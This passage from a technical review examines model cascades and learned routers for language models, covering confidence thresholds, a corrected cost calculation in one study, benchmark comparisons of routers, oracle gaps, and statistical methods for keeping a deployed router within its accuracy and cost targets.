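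An average over model pairs is a poor guide to how a bad pair performs, and bad pairs are easy to find. The most expensive of the eight models was not the most accurate on any of the five benchmarks. On MMLU, the most accurate model, GPT-oss-20B, cost about a ninth as much per query as the most expensive one. A cascade that starts with GPT-oss-20B and escalates to a more expensive, less accurate model must end up less accurate than GPT-oss-20B alone once enough queries escalate. Bouchard's program usually avoids such pairs because it compares accuracy on graded answers, but an operator who pairs models by price alone could choose one.

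On the unsmoothed curves for the pair that the program chose most often on each benchmark, accuracy at some point fell 0.5 to 1.8 points below the curve that steadily diminishing returns would give. Averaging within ten bands of cost cut this shortfall to 0.2 to 0.9 points, which suggests that much of it was due to chance. With a well-chosen pair, large drops in accuracy look uncommon, and small ones are hard to tell from noise.

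Burleigh's study discarded any threshold that another one beat on both cost and accuracy, but it doesn't report how many it discarded. That number would have shown how often a threshold cost more and gave worse results. Most of the 99 thresholds it tried were duplicates, because the three small models produced only 3, 13 and 36 distinct confidence values, which allow at most 4, 14 and 37 different cascades.

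### The same threshold with different models

Of the remaining thresholds, Burleigh chose the cheapest one that kept the cascade's agreement with human scorers, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Threshold | Share escalated | Cascade | Cost saving against large alone |
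|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.802 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.763 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.783 | 81% |

The Claude and GPT cascades scored the same student conversations with the same prompt and almost the same threshold, about 0.8. The Claude cascade escalated 7% of decisions and the GPT cascade 47%, because GPT-5.4 nano tends to report less confidence than its accuracy justifies. Although the confidence scale looks like a probability, an operator could infer almost nothing about cost from the threshold without knowing which model reported the confidence.

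No threshold met the 0.02 limit for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so Burleigh used the one with the best agreement. A finer threshold couldn't have fixed this, because the model gave only three confidence values, all near the top of the scale, with an AUROC of 0.678. It reported at least 99% confidence on the 87% of decisions that the cascade kept, but it was right on only 89.5% of all decisions.

For the Claude models, the 95% confidence interval for the cascade's change in agreement runs from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005. Opus led Haiku by only 0.036, so the data are consistent with the cascade being no better than Haiku alone.

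### A theorem and a 31% saving

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, makes the strongest theoretical case for thresholds and tests them on a working product. The task was to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture from 75,000 search queries typed into photo-management software. The cascade paired a 4-billion-parameter model with a 12-billion-parameter one. Its score was one minus the token margin, converted into a probability of error by isotonic regression. Kotte fitted the conversion on 22,500 queries, chose the threshold on 15,000 and tested the cascade on the remaining 37,500.

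The theorem says that a threshold is the cheapest way to reach an accuracy target, among rules that use only this score, if the error probabilities are calibrated and the large model is equally accurate on whichever queries escalate. The proof compares gains. If the small model has a chance p of being wrong and the large model always has accuracy α, escalating a query raises expected accuracy by

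α − (1 − p).

Each escalation costs the same, so the best policy escalates the queries with the highest p first and stops when average accuracy reaches the target, which amounts to setting a threshold on p.

Kotte checked for adverse selection, which breaks the assumption about the large model. The large model's micro-F1, which penalises both missed and wrong details and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. The assumption failed badly in Burleigh's study. Claude Opus's agreement with human scorers was 0.819 overall but 0.471 on the decisions that reached it, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.770 to 0.669. The studies probably differ partly because more than half of Kotte's photo queries escalated, and a group that large resembles the whole more closely than the hardest 7% does.

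Kotte reports that isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.03. Both figures come from the queries used to fit the regression, which favours the regression. The paper concludes that calibration is the part of a cascade most worth engineering, but this doesn't follow, because isotonic regression doesn't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The advantage over a router that used another score must come from the margin or from how Kotte chose the threshold.

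The cascade reached a micro-F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.847 for the small model alone. Its reported processing time, which the experiment used as its measure of cost, was 31% lower than the large model's. The large model took 3.02 times as long as the small one, and the cascade took 2.08 times as long as the small one.

That cost leaves something out. The formula charges 1 for a query that stays with the small model and 3.02 for one that escalates. But an escalated query pays for both models, so it really costs 1 + 3.02 = 4.02. If e is the share that escalates, the reported figure implies

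(1 − e) × 1 + e × 3.02 = 2.08, so e ≈ 0.535.

About 53% of queries escalate. Charging those queries for both models gives an average cost of 1 + e × 3.02 ≈ 2.61, where e is the share that escalates. This is 13% less than sending every query to the more expensive model. Kotte also gives costs for larger price gaps. They match the formula that leaves out the cheaper model's charge on escalated queries, with the same share escalating, which confirms the omission.

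| Large model's cost, with the small model's as 1 | Reported cost | Reported saving | Cost including both runs | Saving including both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 2.08 | 31% | 2.61 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.14 | 37% | 3.67 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.81 | 42% | 6.35 | 37% |

The cascade still outperforms the alternatives. The weakest alternative used token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and had a reported cost of 2.31. The same correction raises that cost to about 2.96, only 2% cheaper than using the large model alone.

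### Moving a threshold to other queries

Kotte writes that thresholds that work for one workload often fail for another, so operators retune them by hand. A study of one workload can't test this claim, and few studies have tested it directly. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports that little research has examined how reliable confidence-based routing is under distribution shift, a change in the kind of queries a system receives.

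Two results already described, from *CLM-as-a-Judge* and the tests of Laya, are consistent with Kotte's claim.

Studies of other systems that use thresholds are somewhat more encouraging. *CARE* (2026) adds a safety check to medical summaries, with a threshold meant to keep omissions within a risk limit of 15%. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the risk stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tests a method that makes doubtful statements in long answers vaguer. Thresholds from one benchmark of factual writing kept the risk broadly near its target on another, though the trade-off was worse than on the original data.

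The medical thresholds still worked on new datasets because they were stricter than necessary. Risk on their original datasets was well below the limit, which left room for the change. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating, because the transferred thresholds were inefficient. In a cascade, a similar margin means escalating more queries than necessary. An operator who picks the lowest-cost threshold that reaches 90% accuracy has no margin, so even a small change in the queries can push accuracy below the target.

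Burleigh suggests that a well-calibrated score should transfer better, since a score of 0.8 would then mean an 80% chance of a correct answer in each setting. This would make the accuracy of the answers a cascade accepts more stable, but the share of queries that escalate and the large model's accuracy on them could still change.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses one recorded answer from each model to each query. Burleigh ran all the models with a setting that makes their output partly random, so a second run could have given different verdicts and confidence scores for the same student.

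Costs in a replay are calculated from prices at one moment. Bouchard multiplied token counts by May 2026 prices, when Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.10 per million input tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model, now costs the same, so an operator choosing a cheap model today has different options. Even with fixed prices, the replayed cascades often overspent. Two-model cascades that met a budget on the calibration half exceeded it on the test half in 26% to 50% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The average excess was 1% to 5%, but on TriviaQA one case in ten went over by more than 17%.

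Some of the scores are also unavailable for current models. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's API doesn't provide token probabilities and that OpenAI turns them off for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. A cascade that starts with one of those models therefore can't use the results that Bouchard, Zellinger and Thomson, and Kotte obtained from token probabilities.

Replays also don't show how people respond to a cascade. The Khan Academy students had finished their conversations before any model scored them. In a live assessment, the score determines what the student sees next, and the student waits for two models in turn when a decision is escalated. The Claude cascade typically took 2.1 seconds, but 5% of decisions took more than 8.2 seconds. Kotte measured processing times on 100 queries, which can't show how long users would wait if many queries escalated at once and queued for the larger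 model.

The calibration and test queries in these experiments come from the same collection. Splitting a benchmark at random shows how much a result depends on which queries land in each half, but both halves have the same mix of topics and difficulty, while the mix in live traffic can change from one week to the next.

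## Experiments that compare learned routers

A learned router makes its predictions from the query alone, and the operator's setting acts on those predictions, so the operator can control accuracy only as well as the predictions allow. Papers that introduce a router usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper uses its own models, queries and training data.

The first broad comparisons date from 2024. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) compared several routing methods by cost and quality on a set of recorded answers, which it released and many later studies reuse. Ong and colleagues (2024) found that RouteLLM needed about three times as many GPT-4 calls to close half the quality gap on school maths as on open-ended questions.

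A common way to score cost–quality curves also hides cases where a more expensive setting gives worse answers. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) measures the area under the curve after dropping every setting that costs more and scores lower than another, so the remaining curve can only rise.

### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same accuracy

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods under the same set-up on five benchmarks of recorded answers, with pools of 9 to 112 models. The methods included nearest neighbours, clustering, classifiers and pairwise ranking, and most ran with six encoders. Lu and colleagues tuned each combination on validation queries and measured it on separate test queries. They set the cost weight to zero, so each router picked the model it predicted was most likely to be right.

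| Benchmark | Best router | Nearest neighbours | Spread of the top five | Best router's gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 | 30.5 |
| R2-Bench | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 | 11.1 |

The top five methods differed by 0.22 points on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among those they could test. Nearest neighbours, which needs no training beyond storing past results, came first or second on four benchmarks and third on the other, by 0.02 points. Changing the encoder usually changed a strong method's accuracy by less than a point.

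Routing also added very little on RouterBench. IRT-Router scored the same 80.27% there with four of the six encoders, which suggests that it sent every query to one strong model. The best router beat that score by 0.12 points. Bhatti and colleagues report a lower figure for GPT-4 on RouterBench, 77.9%, probably because they scored a different sample. Routing helped more on EmbedLLM, which has 112 models. The oracle beat the best single model by up to 37.2 points across the five benchmarks, so the models do have different strengths that a router could exploit.

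### What the routers learn

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are better on average and very little about which model will get a particular query right. To test this, they separated out the hard queries. A query counts as hard if only one model answers it correctly, or if the best model overall gets it wrong and at most eight models (56 in EmbedLLM's pool of 112) get it right. Routers picked a wrong model 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard queries as on easy ones. Hard queries were a minority of every benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

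The definition of hard queries partly guarantees that result, because a router that always chose the best overall model would fail on most of them. The routers' choices are stronger evidence. Routers mostly chose two or three models, in nearly the same proportions for hard queries as for the full set, although the correct answers to hard queries came from models across the pool.

The routers don't all make the same choices, however. Lu and colleagues compared 66 pairs of routers and found that some pairs picked different models on up to 70% of queries. The typical pair still differed in accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When two routers disagreed, the models they picked were usually both right or both wrong. In roughly 10% to 23% of disagreements, only one router's choice was right, and this was each router about equally often.

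More training helped a little. Lu and colleagues built a second training set with 302,371 queries, compared with 23,027 in the first, each with graded answers from the same nine models. They also used an encoder three times as large and trained it together with the router. These changes raised mean accuracy across eight routers by 1.24 points to 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. Each change alone added less than half a point, and most of the gain came from combining more data with training the encoder. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38% with the larger data set and encoder but no training.

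These experiments suggest that a router needs evidence from an attempt at the answer, such as the first part of a model's reply. A cascade already has this evidence, but generating the attempt costs money.

### How much of the oracle gap a router could close

An oracle is not a fair target for a router, since it can profit from lucky answers. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate two ceilings:

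oracle accuracy = average over queries of P(at least one model is right)

best possible router = average over queries of the highest P(model m is right, given the query).

The second can never exceed the first, and training a better router can't recover any of the difference.

Shihab and colleagues tested routers over eight small open models on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap, or 1.4 to 2.6 points. The samples were small, with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark. After correction for picking the best of eleven policies, the data were consistent with no gain, but also with gains of 12 points or more.

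Lu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of lucky answers directly. They collected ten answers from each of the nine models to 5,000 test queries and counted a model as right on a query if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so single lucky answers seem to explain only about one point of the gap. But the check is loose, because a question that the best model gets right six times in ten counts as fully solved, while a router that chose that model would be right only 60% of the time.

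Chance matters far more when the models are nearly identical. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained the same vision-language model five times from different random starts. Chance alone reproduced 0.096 of the 0.113 oracle gap among the five versions. An operator who adds several variants of one model to a pool could therefore see a large oracle gap that no router can use.

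Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, argues that most of the remaining gap comes from differences in task type. Lee tested 14 current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice with identical settings and randomness set to zero, and 5.37% of the grades still changed. Lee then counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. By that rule, the best single model failed 29 questions that at least one other model answered correctly. Assigning one fixed model to each task type recovered 21 of them, and also splitting by language recovered two more. One such assignment got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69.

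That leaves six questions for a learned router to find, but Lee chose the assignments and scored them on the same questions, which inflates the table's score. Each task type also came from a single source, so recognising the source was enough to identify the type. Lu and colleagues' larger test suggests more room for improvement within each task type. Among the four subject areas with at least 100 test queries, the best router trailed the oracle by 6.5 points on maths and by 15.6 on reading comprehension. Both studies indicate that the differences routers can detect are those between kinds of task.

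### Collapse onto a few models

A router that learns only which model is better on average will overuse that model. Lai and colleagues studied this in routers that pick their highest-scored model within a per-query budget set by the operator. As the budget rose, the routers increasingly chose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would have done as well. Savings were often possible, because on 94.7% of RouterBench queries at least two models at different prices gave acceptable answers.

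To find the source of the preference, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts, its average over all queries and the amount by which it rises or falls on a particular query. They then measured how often each type of router ranked the dearer of two equally good models higher:

| Type of router | Full score | Average part only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's quality) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
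| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The query-specific part favoured neither model, so the preference came from the averages. The over-selection also appeared on the training queries, which means it isn't just a failure to generalise.

Routers can also collapse to the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, was the right choice for 79.3% of queries on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Routers trained to predict the right choice scored 79.3% by choosing Gemma 4 E2B nearly every time, and removing their input features made no difference. The loss was modest on Alpaca, where the collapsed router reached 78.7% and an oracle reached 86.6%, but on medical exam questions the router reached 39.2% and the oracle about 83.3%.

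### Results that favour routing

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for learned routers. It compares ten routing systems using answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. GPT-5 was the strongest of 13 large models, and the best routers beat it by up to 4% or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Avengers-Pro, which assigns each of 64 clusters of queries to a model, was cheaper or more accurate than the alternatives at almost every point on the cost-accuracy curve.

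But routers can get much of this by recognising the dataset. Li and colleagues report every model's accuracy and cost on each of the ten datasets in this test. GPT-5 averages 65.6%, and picking the best model for each dataset would average 68.8%. That relative gain of 4.9% is more than the best router achieved. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-235B scored 53.8% for $0.20 and GPT-5 scored 47.9% for $57.25. The reported figures suggest that sending only SimpleQA and one set of open-ended requests to Qwen3-235B, and the rest to GPT-5, would cost 20% less than using GPT-5 for everything and raise accuracy on both datasets.

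Several other routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. The comparison put some of them at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues ran RouteLLM at a single threshold, 0.5, instead of tuning it to the models. The only commercial router they tested, OpenRouter's automatic one, scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It chose from its own pool of models, which included GPT-5 and which users couldn't change. The test dates from around January 2026, so it is weak evidence about the service now. *RouterArena* (2025) compares commercial routers on a live leaderboard where each system uses its own models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of good routing from that of a good pool.

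Lai and colleagues also report lower costs with EquiRouter, which they trained to rank models for each query and to prefer the cheaper of two equally good ones. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of that model's cost, compared with 97.5% for the best existing router. Its peak accuracy was no higher than the others', as expected from the plateau. Removing the preference for cheaper models only raised the cost from 89.1% to 89.3%, so most of the improvement came from the ranking. This cost measure is also fragile when accuracies are this close. For example, two methods both peaked at 80.54%, but only one counted as matching the strongest model.

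In other studies, the query does carry a usable signal. In a control experiment with models whose specialities were predictable, Cakiroglu and colleagues' router recovered about half of the oracle gap. *VidRouteBench* (2026) tested routing among video generators, some of which were the same system at cheaper and more expensive settings. A router trained on real results gained 0.188 on the benchmark's quality scale, out of a possible 0.642, while one trained on shuffled results gained 0.010. The cheaper setting is evidently good enough for some prompts, and a router can identify them from their wording. The same method found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed language models.

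*Breaking the Tie* (2026) reports that a router trained on average results for clusters of similar queries significantly outperformed competing routers on maths, coding and reasoning. Averaging removes the random variation in single answers, along with whatever is particular to one query, so it could improve a router without contradicting Lu and colleagues' diagnosis. PROTEUS is the largest apparent exception. Bhatti and colleagues report that its accuracy on RouterBench is far above the plateau.

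### What weak predictions do to a setting

Suppose a router chooses between a weak model that is right on 70% of queries and a strong one that is right on 90%, and its score carries no information about the query. If a share r of the queries goes to the strong model, then

accuracy = 70% + r × 20 points.

Moving the threshold changes only r, the share of queries sent to the strong model. To reach 85% accuracy, the operator must send 75% of queries to the strong model, and it doesn't matter which ones. Accuracy never falls as r rises, and an operator who knows both models' average accuracies can calculate the required share in advance. But the router does no better than a random mix, so it saves the operator nothing.

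Real scores carry some information, mostly about the kind of question. A change in the setting then tends to move whole kinds of question at once. Li and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 show how far apart the switching points can be:

| Dataset | Questions | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 | Extra cost of GPT-5 | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 58.6% | 84.9% | $7.87 | $0.15 |
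| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,055 | 64.2% | 86.5% | $53.88 | $0.23 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 60 | 76.7% | 88.3% | $4.26 | $0.61 |

A router that uses only these averages, with a cost weight that allows $0.20 per extra correct answer, sends the science questions to GPT-5 and the programming questions to Qwen3-235B. At $0.25, it sends all the programming questions to GPT-5 too, and accuracy on them rises from 64% to 86%. Raising the limit further changes nothing until $0.61. If an operator's traffic is mostly code, the setting would change accuracy sharply in one narrow range and hardly at all elsewhere, and if it is mostly SimpleQA-style questions, the setting would have no effect at any value.

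When a router collapses, its cost setting can act like an on-off switch. Lu and colleagues tested cost weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and scored each router by (1 − μ) × accuracy − μ × cost, where μ is the weight and the most expensive model costs 1. On RouterBench, IRT-Router scored 0.392, 0.238, 0.136 and 0.034 at the last four weights. These scores lie on a straight line, as they would if the router made the same choices at all four weights. The line corresponds to an accuracy of 49% at about 2% of the most expensive model's cost. With most encoders, the same router was 80% accurate at a weight of zero. Its accuracy therefore fell by about 31 points between weights of 0 and 0.2, and raising the weight further had no effect on accuracy.

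Routers with nearly equal accuracy can respond differently to the same cost weight. With a weight of zero, clustering scored 80.35% on RouterBench and CARROT scored 80.30%. At a weight of 0.5, clustering scored 0.333 and CARROT 0.297, a difference equivalent to 7 points of accuracy at the same cost. This is probably because a router only has to rank the models correctly when the weight is zero, but once it subtracts cost, it also has to predict how much better one model is than another.

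## Whether a router that passes a test keeps its accuracy on new queries

People usually tune a router by keeping the cheapest setting that meets the target on a graded sample, which tends to select settings that scored well on that sample partly by chance.

### Why the cheapest passing setting is often a lucky one

Suppose an operator wants 90% accuracy and tests eleven router settings on 200 graded queries. Ten are cheap and get 88% of queries right in the long run. The eleventh costs more and gets 92% right. Each cheap setting has a 23% chance of passing the test by getting at least 180 queries right. If the ten results were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one cheap setting passed. The operator would then deploy it instead of the setting that meets the target. Settings of the same router give many of the same answers, so the real chance that at least one passes is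 between 23% and 92%.

Bouchard's longer cascades overfitted for the same reason. Choosing settings by price makes the problem worse, because the cheapest settings tend to be closest to the limit.

The same effect makes published results look more precise than they are. Shihab and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the gap between an oracle and the best of eight models on 200 school maths problems. The usual method gave 14.7 to 26.2 points. When they allowed for having picked the best model on the same 200 problems, the interval widened to 4.1 to 35.6 points.

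### An audit on 19 kinds of task

Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often a router that passes a test then fails on new queries. They used recorded answers from RouterBench, which a different team built, and divided them into 19 families of task. Twelve of the families are subjects from the MMLU exam, so the study covers a narrower range of work than 19 unrelated families would.

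For each family, the queries were split at random 20 times. In each split, one fifth of the queries was used to build a menu of candidate routers, one fifth to audit them and choose which to deploy, and the rest to test the deployed router. Because the candidates could decline to answer a query, each of the six contracts set both a maximum error rate on answered queries (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of queries to answer (40% or 60%).

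At least one candidate passed the audit in 91.82% of cases, and the cheapest one that passed was deployed. In 32.22% of those deployments, the router did not meet its contract on the test queries.

One fix is to choose a router on one sample and check it on a second. Under this rule, Hu and colleagues deployed a router in only 63.00% of cases, and 21.08% of the deployments still broke the contract. The second check removes the advantage of a lucky result on the first sample, but it still compares a single measurement with the limit, so a router that is slightly too inaccurate passes nearly half the time. In the example above, a setting that is right on 88% of queries would pass a second check on 200 new queries 23% of the time.

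When the cheapest passing router broke its contract, its accuracy fell short by 3.15 percentage points on average. The median shortfall was 1.94 points, and a tenth of the shortfalls were larger than 7.39. Some of the smallest may be due to chance, because the test samples were also finite.

More than half of the failures came only from answering too few queries. Out of all cases, including those with no deployment, the router only answered too few queries in 16.64%, only made too many errors in 10.83%, and did both in 2.15%. A router that must answer every query can fail only on errors, so the 32.22% figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary cascade or learned router. But the limits were also loose. Even the strictest contract allowed up to 30% errors and required answers to only 60% of queries, and 652 of 1,236 deployments failed under it.

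Learned routers had the same problem. Hu and colleagues built 48 versions of a nearest-neighbour router in the style of CARROT, using ten datasets from LLMRouterBench. The cheapest version that passed the audit failed in 334 of 983 deployments (34%).

### Safety margins and MARC

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as requiring 93% accuracy on the sample when the operator needs 90%. In the example with eleven settings, this cuts each cheap setting's chance of passing from 23% to 1.5%. It also cuts the chance for the good setting, which is right on 92% of queries, from 88% to 36%, so most of the time the operator would have nothing to deploy.

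Hu and colleagues propose a procedure they call MARC, for Menu-Aware Routing Commitment. The main version, MARC-P, works as follows:

1. Draw queries from the audit sample at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original, and recalculate each candidate's error rate and share of queries answered. Do this 1,000 times. This method, the bootstrap, shows how much the results could vary from one sample to another.
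2. For each candidate, take a pessimistic error rate and a pessimistic share answered, each set so that only about a tenth of the redrawn samples look worse.
3. Keep the candidates whose pessimistic figures still clear both limits by at least 5 points.
4. Among the remaining candidates that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest one, deploy the one with the most room to spare. If no candidate remains, refuse to deploy.

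Suppose the contract allows 30% errors and requires the router to answer 60% of queries. A candidate with 26% errors on the audit passes the plain check, but MARC-P rejects it if its pessimistic error rate is 29%, only 1 point below the limit. MARC-P keeps a more expensive candidate with 20% errors on the audit, because its pessimistic rate of 23% is 7 points below the limit.

MARC-P kept the cheapest passing candidate router in 8.68% of cases, replaced it with another in 77.11%, and deployed none in 14.21%. Most of its improvement therefore came from choosing better routers, which cost more per query.

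A second version, MARC-S, accounts for the number of candidates. In each redrawn sample, it finds the candidate whose room to spare fell furthest from its original value. It then subtracts from every candidate's room to spare an amount that this largest fall exceeds in only a tenth of the samples. This is stricter because the correction is based on the largest fall among all the candidates.

### Learn then Test and Pareto Testing

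Older statistical methods offer firmer guarantees. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hypothesis that each setting fails the target. The operator calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing results at least this good if the setting's true accuracy were only just at the target, and accepts the setting if the p-value is small enough.

When many settings are tested, some will get a small p-value by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed chance of a mistake, δ, by the number of settings. With ten settings and δ at 10%, each needs a p-value of 1% or less. At that level, with 200 queries and a 90% target, an exact test for right-or-wrong grades accepts a setting only if it gets at least 190 right, or 95%. A setting whose true accuracy is 92% would pass only about 7% of the time. With 2,000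 queries, the cutoff falls to 91.6%, and the same setting passes 76% of the time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting meets the target, so the operator can deploy the cheapest of them without further correction. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

The guarantee holds even when accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the threshold, unlike the guarantees of earlier methods of this type. This is the most important property for a router whose accuracy rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

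An operator can avoid dividing δ among the settings by testing them one after another, in an order chosen without looking at the test sample, and stopping at the first failure. Starting with the settings most likely to pass is sensible. But if accuracy dips at one setting, testing may stop there and never reach a cheaper setting that would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points and dividing δ among them.

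Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use data to choose the order in which to test settings. They split the graded queries in two. On the first part, they discard every setting that another beats on every measure, such as computation and accuracy, and rank the rest by how likely they look to pass. On the second part, they test the settings in that order until one fails, then choose the passing setting that uses the least computation. They developed this method to speed up a single model by skipping some of its computation, with 6,480 possible settings. Testing them all with Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value about 6,480 times smaller than testing one.

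### What each remedy costs

Hu and colleagues ran all these methods on the same RouterBench splits, with a 10% allowed chance of error for the methods that use one. The table's version of Learn then Test uses Holm's correction, which relaxes the standard a little after each setting that passes. The last column gives the average cost per query in the runs that minimised average cost, relative to the cheapest passing router.

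| Rule | Cases with a deployment | Deployments that broke the contract | Relative cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest passing router | 91.82% | 32.22% | 1.0 |
| Check on a second sample | 63.00% | 21.08% | 0.7 |
| Margin of 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% | 1.4 |
| Margin of 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% | 2.3 |
| Margin of 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% | 3.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| MARC-S with a 2-point margin | 71.93% | 0.21% | 2.6 |
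| Pareto Testing | 84.41% | 0.60% | 3.0 |
| Learn then Test | 78.38% | 0.12% | 3.2 |

Each rule's cost covers only the cases in which it deployed a router, so the costs are only roughly comparable. In cases where both rules in a comparison deployed one, MARC-P chose cheaper routers than Pareto Testing and Learn then Test, and its cost was not clearly different from that of a 10-point margin.

Plain margins perform nearly as well as the more elaborate methods. A 10-point margin deploys about as often as MARC-P and costs about the same, with one more failure per hundred deployments. MARC-P also includes a 5-point margin. In the runs that minimised average cost, 8.36% of MARC-P's deployments failed when that margin was removed, against 9.36% for a plain 5-point margin. At this sample size, the bootstrap therefore prevented failures about as well as a 5-point margin.

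The bootstrap's advantage is that it adapts to the sample. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues increased the audit from 10% to 40% of the queries without changing any rule's settings. With the small audit, a 10-point margin broke the contract in 4.01% of all cases, and MARC-P did so in 1.34%. With the large audit, the figures were 0.44% and 0.42%. An operator using a plain margin has to know how large to make it for a given sample, and these results suggest that 10 points is enough only with a fairly large audit.

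The methods also differ in their guarantees. Learn then Test and Pareto Testing have guarantees that hold for samples of any size. The guarantee for MARC-S holds only as the sample grows very large, and under some technical conditions. MARC-P and the plain margins have no such guarantee. MARC-P's pessimistic figures are calculated for one candidate at a time and don't account for choosing among candidates, so its low failure rate is only an observation about these 19 families. For the learned routers, MARC-P failed in 31 of 828 deployments (3.7%) and Learn then Test in 2 of 616 (0.3%).

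Learn then Test was stricter than it needed to be, with a failure rate of 0.12% when nearly 10% was allowed. This can cost money when the operator refuses to deploy a router and uses something else, perhaps the strongest model for every query. Recorded answers can't be used to measure that cost, so Hu and colleagues assumed hypothetical charges. The cheapest passing router cost about 0.0004 units per query. With a charge of 0.001 per query for a broken contract and 0.0001 for a refusal, deploying the cheapest passing router had the lowest total cost of the four rules they compared. When the charge for a broken contract was 0.1 and the refusal charge stayed at 0.0001, Learn then Test had the lowest total cost, and deploying the cheapest passing router cost 25 times as much.

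### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set a threshold by counting how often it would have failed on a sample. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to learned routers. It sends a query to several models, combines their answers by voting, and limits the chance that none of the chosen models answers correctly.

To set the threshold, RACER finds the strictest one for which

(number of sample queries whose set has no correct model + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

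where n is the number of graded queries and α is the allowed risk. With 999 queries and an α of 10%, the threshold may fail on at most 99 of them. Hao and colleagues prove that the risk on a new query is then at most α, averaged over all the samples the operator could have drawn. One unlucky sample can still give a threshold with a higher risk.

The guarantee is a weak guide to the accuracy of the final answers. The vote can go to a wrong answer even when one model in the set is right. If every model in the pool would be wrong, RACER counts the query as a success as long as it has flagged that no model may be able to answer it. On CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, RACER kept its risk below a 10% limit. In the accuracy results for the same benchmark, 48% to 51% of its final answers were correct. Its best version averaged 62.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, 5 points above the best single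 model, but every model it calls adds to the cost.

*Conformal Cascade* applies the idea to a cascade. Each model produces a set of plausible answers, and the cascade stops when the set contains just one. With K models, the correct answer is in the final set with probability at least 1 − Kα. This bound falls by α with each added model, so it is 85% for three models when α is 5%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, limit the share of all queries on which the cascade accepts a wrong answer. A model that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong adds only 2 percentage points to this share, though its error rate among accepted answers is 20%. Sun and colleagues avoid selection bias by using one set of queries to choose thresholds, a second to pick a configuration and a third to certify it, and they fall back on a preset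 policy if any model fails certification. However, the limit in their main comparison was 45%, and errors on queries that no model accepts don't count towards it, even though those queries still get an answer.

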